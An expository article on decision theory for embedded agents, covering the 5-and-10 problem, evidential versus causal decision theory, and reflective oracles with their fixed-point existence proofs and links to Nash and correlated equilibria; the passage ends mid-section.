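# Fixed-Point Decision Procedures and the Problem of Conditioning on Actions of Probability Zero

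## Decisions by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about

A fixed-point decision procedure is a rule for how an agent chooses when its beliefs about the world include beliefs about its own behaviour. These beliefs partly determine what the agent does, and its behaviour then determines whether they were correct. A fixed point is a state in which the beliefs produce exactly the behaviour they predict. Such an agent may compare its options by working out what to expect given that it takes each one. If it is already certain which option it will take, every other option has probability zero, and the usual definition of conditional probability requires dividing by zero for those options.

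Textbook decision theory mostly avoids this by treating the agent as separate from the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the textbook agent to someone playing a video game. The player presses buttons, the game returns images, and nothing inside the game is a copy or a model of the player. The game is a function from button presses to results, and choosing well means finding the input with the best output. A robot made of the same materials as its surroundings has no such function to use. Its choice is a fact about the world, and in a deterministic world there is only one choice it will make.

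Much of the literature on this problem comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley whose researchers wanted a theory of choice for programs that can read their own source code. The problem also arises for other agents, and game theorists had encountered a version of it earlier, in players who can predict each other.

### Evidential and causal expected utility

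A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if the agent takes the action. Those probabilities have to depend on the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He overlooks the fact that studying raises the probability of passing.

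One way to make the probabilities depend on the action is to use conditional probability, which the ratio formula defines:

P(X | A) = P(X and A) / P(A)

Suppose 60 of 100 students study and 54 of those 60 pass. Then the probability of passing given studying is P(study and pass) / P(study) = 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9. This ratio is defined only when P(study) is above zero. If no student studies, the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined.

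Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an action by expected utility conditional on the agent taking it. Where S ranges over the possible states of the world and u(A, S) is the utility of doing A in state S:

EDT value of A = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

Causal decision theory (CDT) values an action by the expected utility of what it would bring about. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the usual way to compute this, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. Draw the world as a network of causes and effects with the agent's action as one node. Cut the links that run into that node from its own causes, set it by hand to A, and let the effects run forward. This is an intervention, written do(A):

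CDT value of A = Σ P(S | do(A)) × u(A, S)

The two formulas differ when the action is evidence about a state s that it does not influence. In that case, EDT uses P(s | a) and CDT uses P(s) (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*).

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it foresaw the agent taking that box alone, and has left it empty otherwise. Let the predictor be right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and count utility in dollars. Under EDT:

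One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT recommends one box. Under CDT the contents are already fixed, so the choice does not alter the probability q that the million is there. Taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000q and taking both has an expected value of 1,000,000q + 1,000, so CDT recommends both boxes for every value of q. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. The problem of zero probabilities arises whichever answer is right, and it does not require a predictor.

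### A world program with the agent's code inside it

To see where the zeros come from, it helps to write the agent's situation down as a program. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use a world program, which describes the whole situation, including a running copy of the agent, and returns the outcome. Their simplest example is:

W() = $20 if A() = 0, and $15 otherwise

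Here A() is a call to the agent's actual program, not an input supplied from outside. To reason about W, the program A must refer to W, which contains A. This circularity does not prevent anyone from writing the code. Quining, a standard technique, lets a program obtain its own source code, and a theorem of Kleene's guarantees that two programs can each contain a description of the other.

Running the code is harder. Suppose A follows EDT and estimates its conditional expectations by brute force. For each action, it runs W many times with different random events, keeps the runs in which the agent chose that action, and averages the utility over those. But every run of W includes a run of A, which starts its own runs of W. Each level needs a result from the level below it, and there is no lowest level, so the computation never finishes, however fast the computer is. Taylor (2018), in *EDT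 solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, makes the same point about a fully Bayesian version of EDT, which considers every possible world and conditions on each action in turn. Each of those worlds contains a running copy of the EDT algorithm, so the procedure never finishes without some separate method for finding a fixed point.

The way out is to stop simulating and work out what a correct answer would have to look like. Take an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that its beliefs give to its choosing 1. Put those beliefs through the decision rule, and the result is some actual probability f(p) that it chooses 1. The beliefs are right exactly when

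f(p) = p

This is an equation to solve rather than a simulation to run, and its solutions are the fixed points. Nothing so far guarantees that a solution exists. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road still under construction, when the builders will see the map and build the road so as to make it wrong. An agent's predictions of its own actions can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent chooses 1 whenever it thinks 1 less likely than not, and 0 whenever it thinks 1 more likely than not. Then f(p) is 1 for p below one half and 0 for p above it, so the only possible solution is p = 1/2, and this is a solution only if the agent can randomise there. The reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs which themselves use the device, supplies randomness of this kind.

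The same consistency requirement applies to agents that have to learn what world they are in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) deals with Bayesian agents whose hypotheses must include universes that contain agents of their own type.

### Nash equilibrium as a familiar case

Game theory has long had an answer to one form of this circularity. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

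| | Second plays heads | Second plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| First plays heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| First plays tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose both players are deterministic programs that predict each other perfectly. If the first plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. The first predicts that and switches to tails, the second then switches to heads, and so on, so no pair of definite choices is stable. Neither program can find out what the other will do by running it, because the other would be doing the same, and both would loop forever. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore as saying that a machine that knows its opponent's design can predict it perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

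A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Strategies may be random. In Matching Pennies, if the second player plays heads with probability q, the first player's expected payoff is q from heads and 1 − q from tails, so the first is willing to randomise only when q is one half. The same reasoning applies to the second player, so the only equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin. Each player then has an accurate belief about the other and plays a best response given that belief, so the equilibrium is a fixed point in the sense above.

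The game is easier in one respect than the case of an agent reasoning about itself, because a player in a Nash equilibrium can value a move that it never makes. If the second player always played heads, the first would never play tails, but it could still calculate that tails would have a payoff of zero by holding the second player's strategy fixed and varying only its own move. This is a causal way of valuing moves. An agent that follows EDT and is certain of its own move has no equivalent calculation for the moves it is certain not to make.

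### The 5-and-10 problem

The problem is almost insultingly simple. An agent may take a 5 dollar bill or a 10 dollar bill, and cares only about the money. Taking the 5 is worth 0.5 and taking the 10 is worth 1. As a world program:

W() = 0.5 if A() = 5, and 1 if A() = 10

Nobody is predicting anything and no fact about the bills is hidden, so the agent should take the 10. Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a short note from a December 2013 workshop, is an early written account of the problem. It concerns agents that search for mathematical proofs about their own actions, and credits Vladimir Slepnev with a concrete example of such an agent whose reasoning leads it to take the 5.

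The probabilistic version needs no proofs. Let the world be deterministic, let the agent know its own source code, and suppose its world model gives probability 1 to its taking the 5. Under EDT the value of the 5 is 0.5, as it should be. For the 10 the agent needs the probability of getting 1 given that it takes the 10, and the ratio formula gives

P(gets 1 and takes 10) / P(takes 10) = 0 / 0

In the world program, taking the 10 yields 1. But the ratio formula uses only the agent's probabilities, so it leaves the expected utility of taking the 10 undefined if the agent gives that action probability zero. To compare the two bills, the agent's procedure must supply a value. If that value is below 0.5, the agent takes the 5. Its belief that it would take the 5 is then true, so no later observation will correct the agent. Taylor claims only that EDT *could* end up always taking the 5 in this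 way, depending on the other details of the decision procedure. A separate derivation is needed to show how many such states there are and why the definition of a fixed point does not exclude the bad ones.

It is hard to imagine a person getting stuck like this. Demski and Garrabrant consider someone who knows that she will take the 10 and tries to picture taking the 5. She may reach a silly conclusion, such as that she would have to be blind, but it does no harm because it is about the worse option, and she still takes the 10. The formal agent gets stuck because its silly conclusion is about the better option.

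One can also rule out zero-probability actions by assumption. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action positive probability because, they argue, an agent could not deliberate about an action on which it cannot condition. They acknowledge that the model then does not match the agent's actual policy, which is deterministic.

CDT doesn't have this gap because it never divides by the probability of an action. The agent values the 10 by setting its own output to 10 and calculating the result, which is 1. It values the 5 the same way, at 0.5, so it takes the 10 even if it was certain it would take the 5. After arguing for EDT in *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) counts the need to condition on the impossible as an important argument for CDT that he had left out.

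The endless simulation also goes away, at least in this problem. Each world that CDT considers still contains a running copy of the CDT algorithm, but, as Taylor points out, the intervention discards that copy's output. If the copy affects nothing else, the agent's world model can leave it out, and a fully Bayesian CDT agent is possible in principle. This reasoning applies to a single agent with no predictors. If another part of the world depends on what the algorithm computes, the agent still has to work out that computation.

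Sealing off the action from the rest of the world is a substantive assumption even when there is only one agent. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat and whose actions require different amounts of computation. A model that treats the action as a single node and ignores the physical process behind it may miss that some actions carry a greater risk of overheating. They also doubt that there is always a clear place to separate the action from the rest of the world, since a physically accurate description contains transistors but nothing labelled "the agent's action".

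When a CDT agent in a deterministic universe takes the 10, the past and the laws of physics together imply that it does. In the imagined world that the intervention produces, the agent takes the 5 after the same past, so a physical law must have failed at the moment of choice. This hardly matters for the two bills, because the payoff depends only on which bill the agent picks up. Taylor worries that a broken law could have other consequences that the agent does care about.

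Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga have built cases where it does matter, and *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco, 2023) describes one of their bets. An agent is very confident of a deterministic theory of physics. Raising its hand accepts a bet that pays if the theory is true, and keeping its hand down accepts a bet that pays the same sum if the theory is false. Raising the hand looks like the obvious choice. But if the agent is certain both of the theory and that it will raise its hand, CDT might evaluate keeping the hand down by imagining a world with the same past in which a law is broken. The theory is false in that world, so the bet against it pays. CDT then values the two bets equally, even though the agent is certain that the theory is true.

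The full argument against CDT pairs this bet with a Newcomb problem. Fusco thinks CDT can survive it, because an agent's probabilities shift while it deliberates and the two problems need not start from the same probabilities. Kment concedes more in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. He would have the agent use EDT when it evaluates an option on the assumption that facts outside its influence determine what it does, and CDT in other cases.

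## Reflective oracles: consistent answers to self-referential questions

Intervention lets a CDT agent ignore the copy of itself inside its world model, but the rest of the world may contain other agents trying to predict it. The agents still need predictions that stay true once everyone acts on them. Fallenstein and colleagues use an oracle to supply these predictions. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary black box that a program can query in a single step, however hard the answer would be to compute.

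### A program that contradicts its own prediction

Suppose that the box makes definite predictions: given the source code of a program, it returns the program's output. Anyone can then write a program M that looks up its own output and returns the opposite:

M() = 1 − O(M)

If the box returns 1, M returns 0, and if the box returns 0, M returns 1, so the prediction is false either way and no such box can exist. A more powerful box of the usual kind doesn't help. For example, a halting oracle, which correctly reports whether an ordinary program ever stops, is enough to predict every ordinary program, but it cannot in general predict programs that call an oracle themselves.

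Fallenstein and colleagues change two things. A query now concerns a probability (is the chance that M returns 1 above or below p?), and the oracle may answer at random. The liar program becomes

M() = 1 − O(M, 1/2)

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. As with the earlier agent that chooses whichever action it thinks less likely, only x = 1/2 is consistent. If x were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, and if x were above 1/2, it would have to answer 0 every time. At x = 1/2, M returns 1 with probability exactly at the threshold, so either answer is allowed. The oracle can therefore toss a fair coin, which in turn makes M return 1 half the time.

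Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must answer the liar's query with a fair coin. A different threshold would require a biased coin. For M() = 1 − O(M, 0.3), the same reasoning gives x = 0.7, because M then returns 1 with probability 0.3.

### The two conditions

The programs in this setting are ordinary programs that can also toss a coin of any rational bias and call the oracle. Calls are independent of one another, even when a program repeats a query. A table of the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query therefore describes an oracle completely.

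Take a program M that halts with probability 1 and returns either 0 or 1. An oracle O is reflective on the query (M, p) if

P(M() = 1) > p implies that O(M, p) = 1 with certainty

P(M() = 1) < p implies that O(M, p) = 0 with certainty

Neither condition applies at equality. An oracle is reflective on a set of queries if it meets both conditions for every query in the set, and is called reflective if it meets them for all queries.

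The conditions are circular because M may call the oracle, so P(M() = 1) can depend on the same table of answers that the conditions test. A reflective oracle is a table that is correct about programs that use that table, which makes it a fixed point.

A program can still learn a lot from a reflective oracle. For the liar program, the oracle answers 1 with certainty at a threshold of 0.49 and 0 with certainty at 0.51. By repeatedly halving the interval, a program can find its own probability of returning 1 to any precision, but it cannot predict the oracle's next random answer.

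### Why a reflective oracle exists

For a single query, one can find the fixed points by hand. One takes any value of x and works out which values would be permitted corrections, meaning answers that would be right if programs were run with the current oracle. The table does this for the liar and for an echo program, M() = O(M, 1/2), which returns whatever the oracle answers. The echo program comes from the Alignment Forum post *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles*.

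| Oracle's probability x of answering 1 | Permitted corrections for the liar | Permitted corrections for the echo program |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 only | 0 only |
| Exactly 1/2 | Anything from 0 to 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | 0 only | 1 only |

The oracle is reflective on the query when x is one of the corrections permitted for x. This happens only at 1/2 for the liar, and at 0, 1/2 and 1 for the echo program.

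The middle row makes a consistent answer possible. The graph of the liar's permitted corrections against x runs along the top, drops vertically at 1/2, and continues along the bottom. The vertical drop crosses the diagonal, where the correction equals x. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at 1/2, the graph would have a gap there instead and would never touch the diagonal.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalises this picture, and game theorists use it to prove that Nash equilibria exist. Let K be a non-empty, compact and convex set. Convex means that K contains every average of two of its points, and in finite dimensions compact means closed and bounded. Let f assign to each point x of K a set f(x) of points of K, such that

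- f(x) is never empty,
- f(x) is always convex,
- f has a closed graph: if points xₙ converge to x, and points yₙ in f(xₙ) converge to y, then y is in f(x).

Then some x in K is a member of f(x).

There are infinitely many queries, so the proof needs the infinite-dimensional version of the theorem, which Ky Fan published in 1952. Fallenstein and colleagues apply it to pairs of lists. One list, query(M, p), gives the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each query. The other, eval(M), gives a number for each program, which is meant to equal the program's probability of returning 1. A half-finished computation also counts as a program, so what remains of M after one step has its own entry.

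The map f takes such a pair to the set of its permitted corrections. The corrected query(M, p) must be 1 if the old eval(M) is above p and 0 if it is below p, and it may be anything from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. The corrected eval(M) has to agree with the old lists one step ahead. If M has halted with output 0 or 1, its entry is that output. If M tosses a coin and becomes N with probability r and N′ otherwise, its entry is

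r × eval(N) + (1 − r) × eval(N′)

An oracle call works like a coin toss whose bias is the relevant entry of the query list.

We can now check the theorem's conditions. Every entry lies between 0 and 1, so the set of all pairs of lists is compact and convex. At least one permitted correction always exists, because the rules never require two different values for the same entry. The rules independently confine each entry to a single number or an interval, so the average of two permitted corrections is also permitted.

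The graph is closed if, whenever a sequence of pairs and a sequence of corrections to them both converge, the limit of the corrections is a correction to the limit of the pairs. The one-step rules use only sums and products, so they still hold in the limit. If eval(M) is above p in the limit, then it is above p from some point in the sequence onward. Every correction from that point on has query(M, p) = 1, so the limit of the corrections does too. The same argument gives 0 when eval(M) is below p in the limit. If eval(M) equals p in the limit, any value of query(M, p) from 0 to 1 is permitted, so the limit of the corrections is allowed whatever value it takes.

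So a fixed point exists, and it is a reflective oracle. Induction on the number of steps T shows that eval(M) is at least the probability that M returns 1 within T steps, and at most the probability that M does not return 0 within T steps. If M halts with probability 1, both bounds converge to the probability that M returns 1 as T grows, so eval(M) equals that probability. The rules for the query list are then the two reflection conditions.

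The same argument proves a stronger result, which the theorem about games below relies on. If we fix the oracle's answers to some queries in advance, in any way we like, there is still an oracle that gives those answers and is reflective on all the remaining queries.

### A CDT agent that makes one oracle call

Given the oracle, the agent is a very short program. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1. Let W(a) be a program that returns the outcome when the agent's output is replaced by a. If the agent is unsure what world it is in, W first draws a hypothesis at random according to the agent's beliefs and then runs it. Let u give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The agent has to find the action with the higher expected u(W(a)).

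Simulating W(0) and W(1) could again loop forever, since W may contain other agents of the same kind. Fallenstein and colleagues instead write a comparison program E, where flip(r) returns 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise:

E() = flip( (u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1) / 2 )

The difference in utility lies between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and halving turns it into a number between 0 and 1, which E uses as the bias of a coin. The agent is then

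A() = O(E, 1/2)

The claim is that A chooses an action of maximal expected utility exactly when O is reflective on the query (E, 1/2). For the proof, take expectations:

P(E() = 1) = ( expected u(W(1)) − expected u(W(0)) + 1 ) / 2

This probability is above one half if action 1 has the higher expected utility, below one half if action 0 does, and equal to one half in a tie. An oracle that is reflective on (E, 1/2) answers 1 for certain when the probability is above one half and 0 for certain when it is below. Since A's action is the oracle's answer, reflectivity on this query is equivalent to A maximising expected utility. In a tie the oracle may answer either way, and either action is optimal.

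Each agent makes a single oracle call and stops, so any world program that halts apart from its agents also halts when it includes them. With more than two actions, the agent compares action 1 with action 0, then action 2 with the winner, and so on.

In the 5-and-10 problem, let action 1 be taking the 10. The utilities are 1 and 0.5, so E returns 1 with probability (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Every reflective oracle therefore answers 1 with certainty, and the agent takes the 10. This is guaranteed because the agent's output is replaced inside W. An EDT agent has no such guarantee, because it conditions on its output instead.

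### Agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium

Suppose n such agents share one world, and let F be the program that takes all their actions and returns the outcome. For each agent i, W_i(a) runs F with agent i's action set to a and the other agents' actions computed by running those agents. E_i and A_i are built from W_i as before. E_i therefore runs the other agents, whose code refers to their own comparison programs, which run agent i. Quining lets the programs refer to one another's code, and the oracle gives consistent answers despite the loop.

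Let s_i be the probability that A_i returns 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the strategies s_1, …, s_n form a Nash equilibrium of the game exactly when O is reflective on all the queries (E_i, 1/2). This follows directly from the single-agent result, by which agent i plays a best response to the others exactly when O is reflective on (E_i, 1/2).

Matching Pennies shows how the oracle settles on the coin tosses. Let 1 stand for heads, and let s₁ and s₂ be the players' probabilities of heads. The first player, who wins on a match, expects s₂ from heads and 1 − s₂ from tails, so

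P(E₁() = 1) = ( s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1 ) / 2 = s₂

The second player wins on a mismatch, and the same calculation gives P(E₂() = 1) = 1 − s₁. Suppose that s₂ is above one half. The oracle must then answer 1 to the first player's query, so s₁ = 1. But this makes P(E₂() = 1) equal to 0, so s₂ = 0, a contradiction. If s₂ is below one half, then s₁ = 0, P(E₂() = 1) = 1 and s₂ = 1, again a contradiction. So s₂ is one half, and s₁ must be too, since any other value would make s₂ equal to 0 or 1. Neither player contains an instruction to randomise, so all the randomness comes from the oracle, when the two options are exactly equal.

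Fallenstein and colleagues compare their conditions to self-ratification, an idea they take from James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action is self-ratifying if it is still the best one according to causal decision theory after the agent updates on the fact that it is taking that action. Choosing heads against a good predictor fails this test, because the choice is evidence that the opponent has foreseen it, but tossing a coin passes.

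Leike and colleagues extend the result to interactions that last for many steps. They prove that mutually optimal policies exist in any computable environment with several agents who know the environment and each other's policies, and that programs with a reflective oracle can carry out these policies. The policies are optimal even after histories that the agents reach with probability zero.

Games can also be used to construct oracles. For any finite set of n queries whose programs call the oracle only about queries in the set, at most B times each, Fallenstein and colleagues construct an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give the answers of an oracle that is reflective on those queries. Each query has a main player, whose probability of playing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. Since a program may ask the same question several times and needs independent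 answers, each main player also has B copies. Each copy faces a further player in a variant of Matching Pennies that forces the copy's probabilities to match the main player's. Any method for finding Nash equilibria will therefore find the part of a reflective oracle that covers these queries.

### Many oracles, and no rule for choosing one

The converse of the equilibrium theorem also holds, and it matters more for the rest of the subject. Every Nash equilibrium of a game with fixed rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. To construct the oracle, we set its answers to the n comparison queries to the equilibrium probabilities. By the stronger existence result, some oracle gives these answers and is reflective on every other query. It is also reflective on the n comparison queries because the strategies are an equilibrium.

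Consider two friends who have agreed to meet at a café, have forgotten to say which one, and can't reach each other. Meeting at the good café is worth 1 to each of them, meeting at the bad café is worth 0.5, and missing each other is worth 0. If one friend goes to the good café with probability s, the good café is worth s to the other and the bad one 0.5 × (1 − s), so the good café is better exactly when s is above one third. There are three equilibria:

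| Each friend's probability of choosing the good café | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each of these corresponds to a reflective oracle. Under some of those oracles, both friends go to the bad café, and each maximises expected utility given a correct prediction of the other. The two conditions don't favour the oracles under which they go to the good one. The construction shows that agents can reason consistently about each other, but the oracle determines which equilibrium they play.

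It also assumes that they all have the same oracle. If one friend's oracle has them meeting at the good café and the other's has them meeting at the bad one, they miss each other. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for human players. They think it is more sensible for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. More speculatively, they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture.

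This weakens the claim that reflective oracles provide a foundation for game theory. Classical game theorists have to explain why the players would all expect the same equilibrium, whereas the reflective oracle setup assumes this shared expectation by having every player consult the same oracle.

### Programs that may never halt

So far every program has halted with probability 1. A program that sometimes runs forever has a gap in its output probabilities. Suppose that M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never stops. The condition for answering 0 needs a small change to cover this case:

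P(M() = 1) > p implies that O(M, p) = 1 with certainty

P(M() = 0) > 1 − p implies that O(M, p) = 0 with certainty

For halting programs this is equivalent to the earlier version. For the program in the example, the oracle must answer 1 at every threshold below 0.3 and 0 at every threshold above 0.8. Between 0.3 and 0.8 neither condition applies. The existence proof already covers this case, since it only bounds eval(M) between the probability of returning 1 and the probability of not returning 0.

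The oracle can thus assign the missing probability of 0.5 in any way. If its answers switch from 1 to 0 at a threshold of 0.6, it treats M as returning 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Other programs can find this threshold by binary search, so they all assign the missing probability in the same way. Leike and colleagues call this assignment completing the program's output distribution.

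The published definitions differ slightly here. Leike and colleagues let the oracle randomise arbitrarily between 0.3 and 0.8. A search for the crossover then ends at a random point, and they define the completed probability as the average of that point. Wyeth and colleagues require a single crossover point, which makes programs with more than two possible outputs easier to handle. Each output has its own crossover, and these must add up to 1.

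This is a second source of multiplicity, besides the choice between equilibria. For a program that never halts, the crossover can be any number from 0 to 1, including uncomputable numbers. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that for every probability distribution over sequences of symbols, some reflective oracle lets a program sample from it. No single oracle does this for all distributions, since there are more distributions than programs. The completed probabilities matter most for universal predictors, which average over all programs, including those that never halt. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies one such predictor.

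The freedom to fill gaps also answers an objection about players who have to learn each other's strategies. A rational player randomises only when two actions have exactly the same expected utility. Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young added a small random real number to each payoff, so an exact tie has probability zero. In repeated Matching Pennies, the players then almost surely never randomise, and players who don't randomise either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict.

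Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework has only countably many strategies and does not allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs, and that their players' beliefs average over all programs, including those that do not halt. The oracle fills in the probabilities that these programs leave missing, which lets it shift the averages enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value. This reply is mathematically sufficient, but it gives the players a strange reason to randomize, since their doing so depends on the oracle treating programs that do not halt in just the way that balances the payoffs.

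### Approximating an oracle by computation

No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers, even roughly. If one could, a liar program could compute the oracle's answer about the liar's own output to within 1/3 and output the opposite. The liar's output would then be deterministic, so the oracle would have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty. An estimate within 1/3 is enough to tell which, so the liar's output would contradict the oracle's answer.

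Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable, which is weaker than being computable. A program can print a series of guesses for each answer that converges to the right value, but nobody can tell how close the latest guess is.

The program works through a numbered list of all queries. At stage k it gives each of the first k queries a provisional answer, a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It then tests these answers by running the programs the queries refer to for k steps. Where a program calls the oracle, the test uses the provisional answer and discards a small amount of probability to allow for rounding error. The test therefore never overestimates how likely an output is, and it never rejects rounded versions of correct answers. If the provisional answers pass, the search moves to stage k + 1, which has a finer grid and one more query, and changes each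 old answer by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries different answers at an earlier stage.

Each stage has finitely many options, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The answers therefore converge, and their limit is a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues show that the search never runs out of branches by using the earlier theorem that some reflective oracle exists, since that oracle's rounded answers pass the test at every stage. The algorithm is explicit, but the proof that it succeeds still relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to programs with any finite number of possible outputs. They also note that not every reflective oracle is limit computable, because the gaps left by programs that run forever can be filled with uncomputable numbers.

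The search settles on one oracle, but the choice is arbitrary because it depends on how the queries are numbered and the order in which the program tries the branches. For the echo program, 0, 1/2 and 1 are all acceptable answers, and the search may return whichever it tries first.

Limit computability also shows that no single method can extract correct answers about halting from every reflective oracle, even though these oracles answer questions about programs' outputs. Suppose such a method existed. It would work on the limit computable oracle, so a program with access to that oracle could decide halting. The program could then determine when the guesses for the oracle had come close enough to their limit, and so compute the oracle's answer about itself. That would bring back the liar's contradiction, so the randomness at the thresholds must remove enough information to rule out such a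 method.

### Drawing one oracle for everyone

In the café game, the friends could do well by flipping a public coin and going to the good café on heads and the bad one on tails. They would always meet, for an average utility of 0.75. A reflective oracle can't produce this behaviour because it answers each call independently. If each friend chooses each café half the time, they miss each other half the time.

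*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* adds a public coin to the construction. All programs use the same complete table of definite answers, drawn from a probability distribution D, instead of getting a random answer to each call. D is reflective if, whenever it gives positive probability to the answer *a* for program M, *a* is a correct answer to M's query according to D conditioned on M having received *a*.

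In games, these distributions correspond exactly to correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only their own action, and no player can expect to gain by choosing a different one. The friends' public coin is an example. A friend whose answer is "bad café" knows that the other has received the same answer, so going to the bad café is worth 0.5 and going to the good one is worth 0.

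Conditioning on the answer is essential. The *MIRIx Stanford report*, on a workshop in May 2015, describes an earlier attempt that used a distribution over definite oracles but did not condition on the answer. Each action that a player might take had to be best against the overall distribution of the others' actions. Under the public coin, the other friend goes to the good café half the time overall, so the good café is worth 0.5 and the bad one 0.25. The bad café is therefore not a best choice, so the public coin fails the requirement. The workshop participants called this concept a joint Nash equilibrium and ran out of time before finding a version that gave correlated equilibria.

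The definition does not constrain answers that have probability zero. This is harmless for causal agents, because a friend who is certain to receive the answer "good café" can evaluate the bad café without conditioning on being sent there.

The new version covers only a finite set of programs, all of which provably halt, and no program's query may depend on the distribution of its own answer. This last restriction excludes both the liar and the echo program. Conditioning on the answer 1 makes that answer certain, which leaves the liar's query with no correct answer.

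In return, the set of reflective distributions is convex, meaning that any mixture of two reflective distributions is also reflective. Mixtures of reflective oracles need not be reflective, since reflective oracles can answer the echo program's query only with 0, 1/2 or 1. Convexity matters for studying how behaviour changes when the game changes. Suppose someone pays each friend an amount c for going to the good café, or fines them if c is negative. Below c = −1 the only equilibrium has both friends at the bad café, and above c = 0.5 the only one has both at the good café. Between these values both equilibria exist, along with a mixed one whose probability of the good café falls as c rises. Any rule that picks one equilibrium for each c must therefore jump at some value of c.

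Reflective distributions don't need to jump, because in the range where both equilibria exist, every mixture of them is also available. A follow-up post, *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, proves more generally that the set of reflective distributions is nonempty and convex for any parameters of a game, and that the map from parameters to these sets has a closed graph. These are the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, so one could use the map in a further fixed-point argument, for instance about players who take into account how their own policies affect the equilibrium. Reflective distributions may also be easier to compute. Algorithms can find approximate correlated equilibria in polynomial time, and *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* conjectures that the same is true of approximate reflective distributions for a finite set of queries.

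## Why conditioning on an action of probability zero leaves several fixed points

A CDT agent takes the $10 bill under every reflective oracle because its comparison program replaces the agent's output. An EDT agent must instead condition on its output without replacing it. In *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, Taylor guesses that if such an agent used an ordinary reflective oracle, the oracle would return arbitrary results when conditioning on an action of probability zero, and the agent could settle on either bill. Taylor had not checked this guess, but a short check confirms it.

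### Conditioning by repeated sampling

Suppose that one run of the world program reports both the agent's action and the resulting utility u, which lies between 0 and 1. This program then samples the utility of action a:

C_a(): run the world program once. If the agent took a, return flip(u). Otherwise start again.

Statisticians call this rejection sampling. The probability that C_a stops on run k and returns 1 is

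(1 − P(a))ᵏ⁻¹ × P(a) × E(u | a)

If P(a) > 0, summing these over all k gives P(C_a() = 1) = E(u | a), which is the EDT value of a. The agent only queries the oracle about C_a and never runs it, so it avoids the endless simulation that made the brute-force version of EDT fail.

C_a needs 1/P(a) runs on average, so an action with probability one in a thousand takes about a thousand runs. If P(a) is zero, C_a never halts, and the oracle can assign any probability from 0 to 1 to C_a returning 1, as it can for any program that never halts.

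This freedom is harmless for prediction. Wyeth and colleagues encounter it when they show that an oracle program can reproduce any probability distribution over sequences that an ordinary program can approximate to any chosen precision. After a history of probability zero, their program may never halt, and the oracle then fills in the next symbol's probabilities arbitrarily. This doesn't change the distribution, because any continuation of such a history also has probability zero. Kusum likewise allows any conditional probabilities after such histories. An EDT agent, however, uses the arbitrary probabilities that follow an action to decide whether to take it, and that decision can be the reason the action has probability zero.

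### The 5-and-10 problem on a reflective oracle

Let action 1 be taking the 10 and action 0 be taking the 5. The EDT agent is the earlier CDT agent with the samplers in place of the interventions:

E() = flip( (C₁₀() − C₅() + 1) / 2 )

A() = O(E, 1/2)

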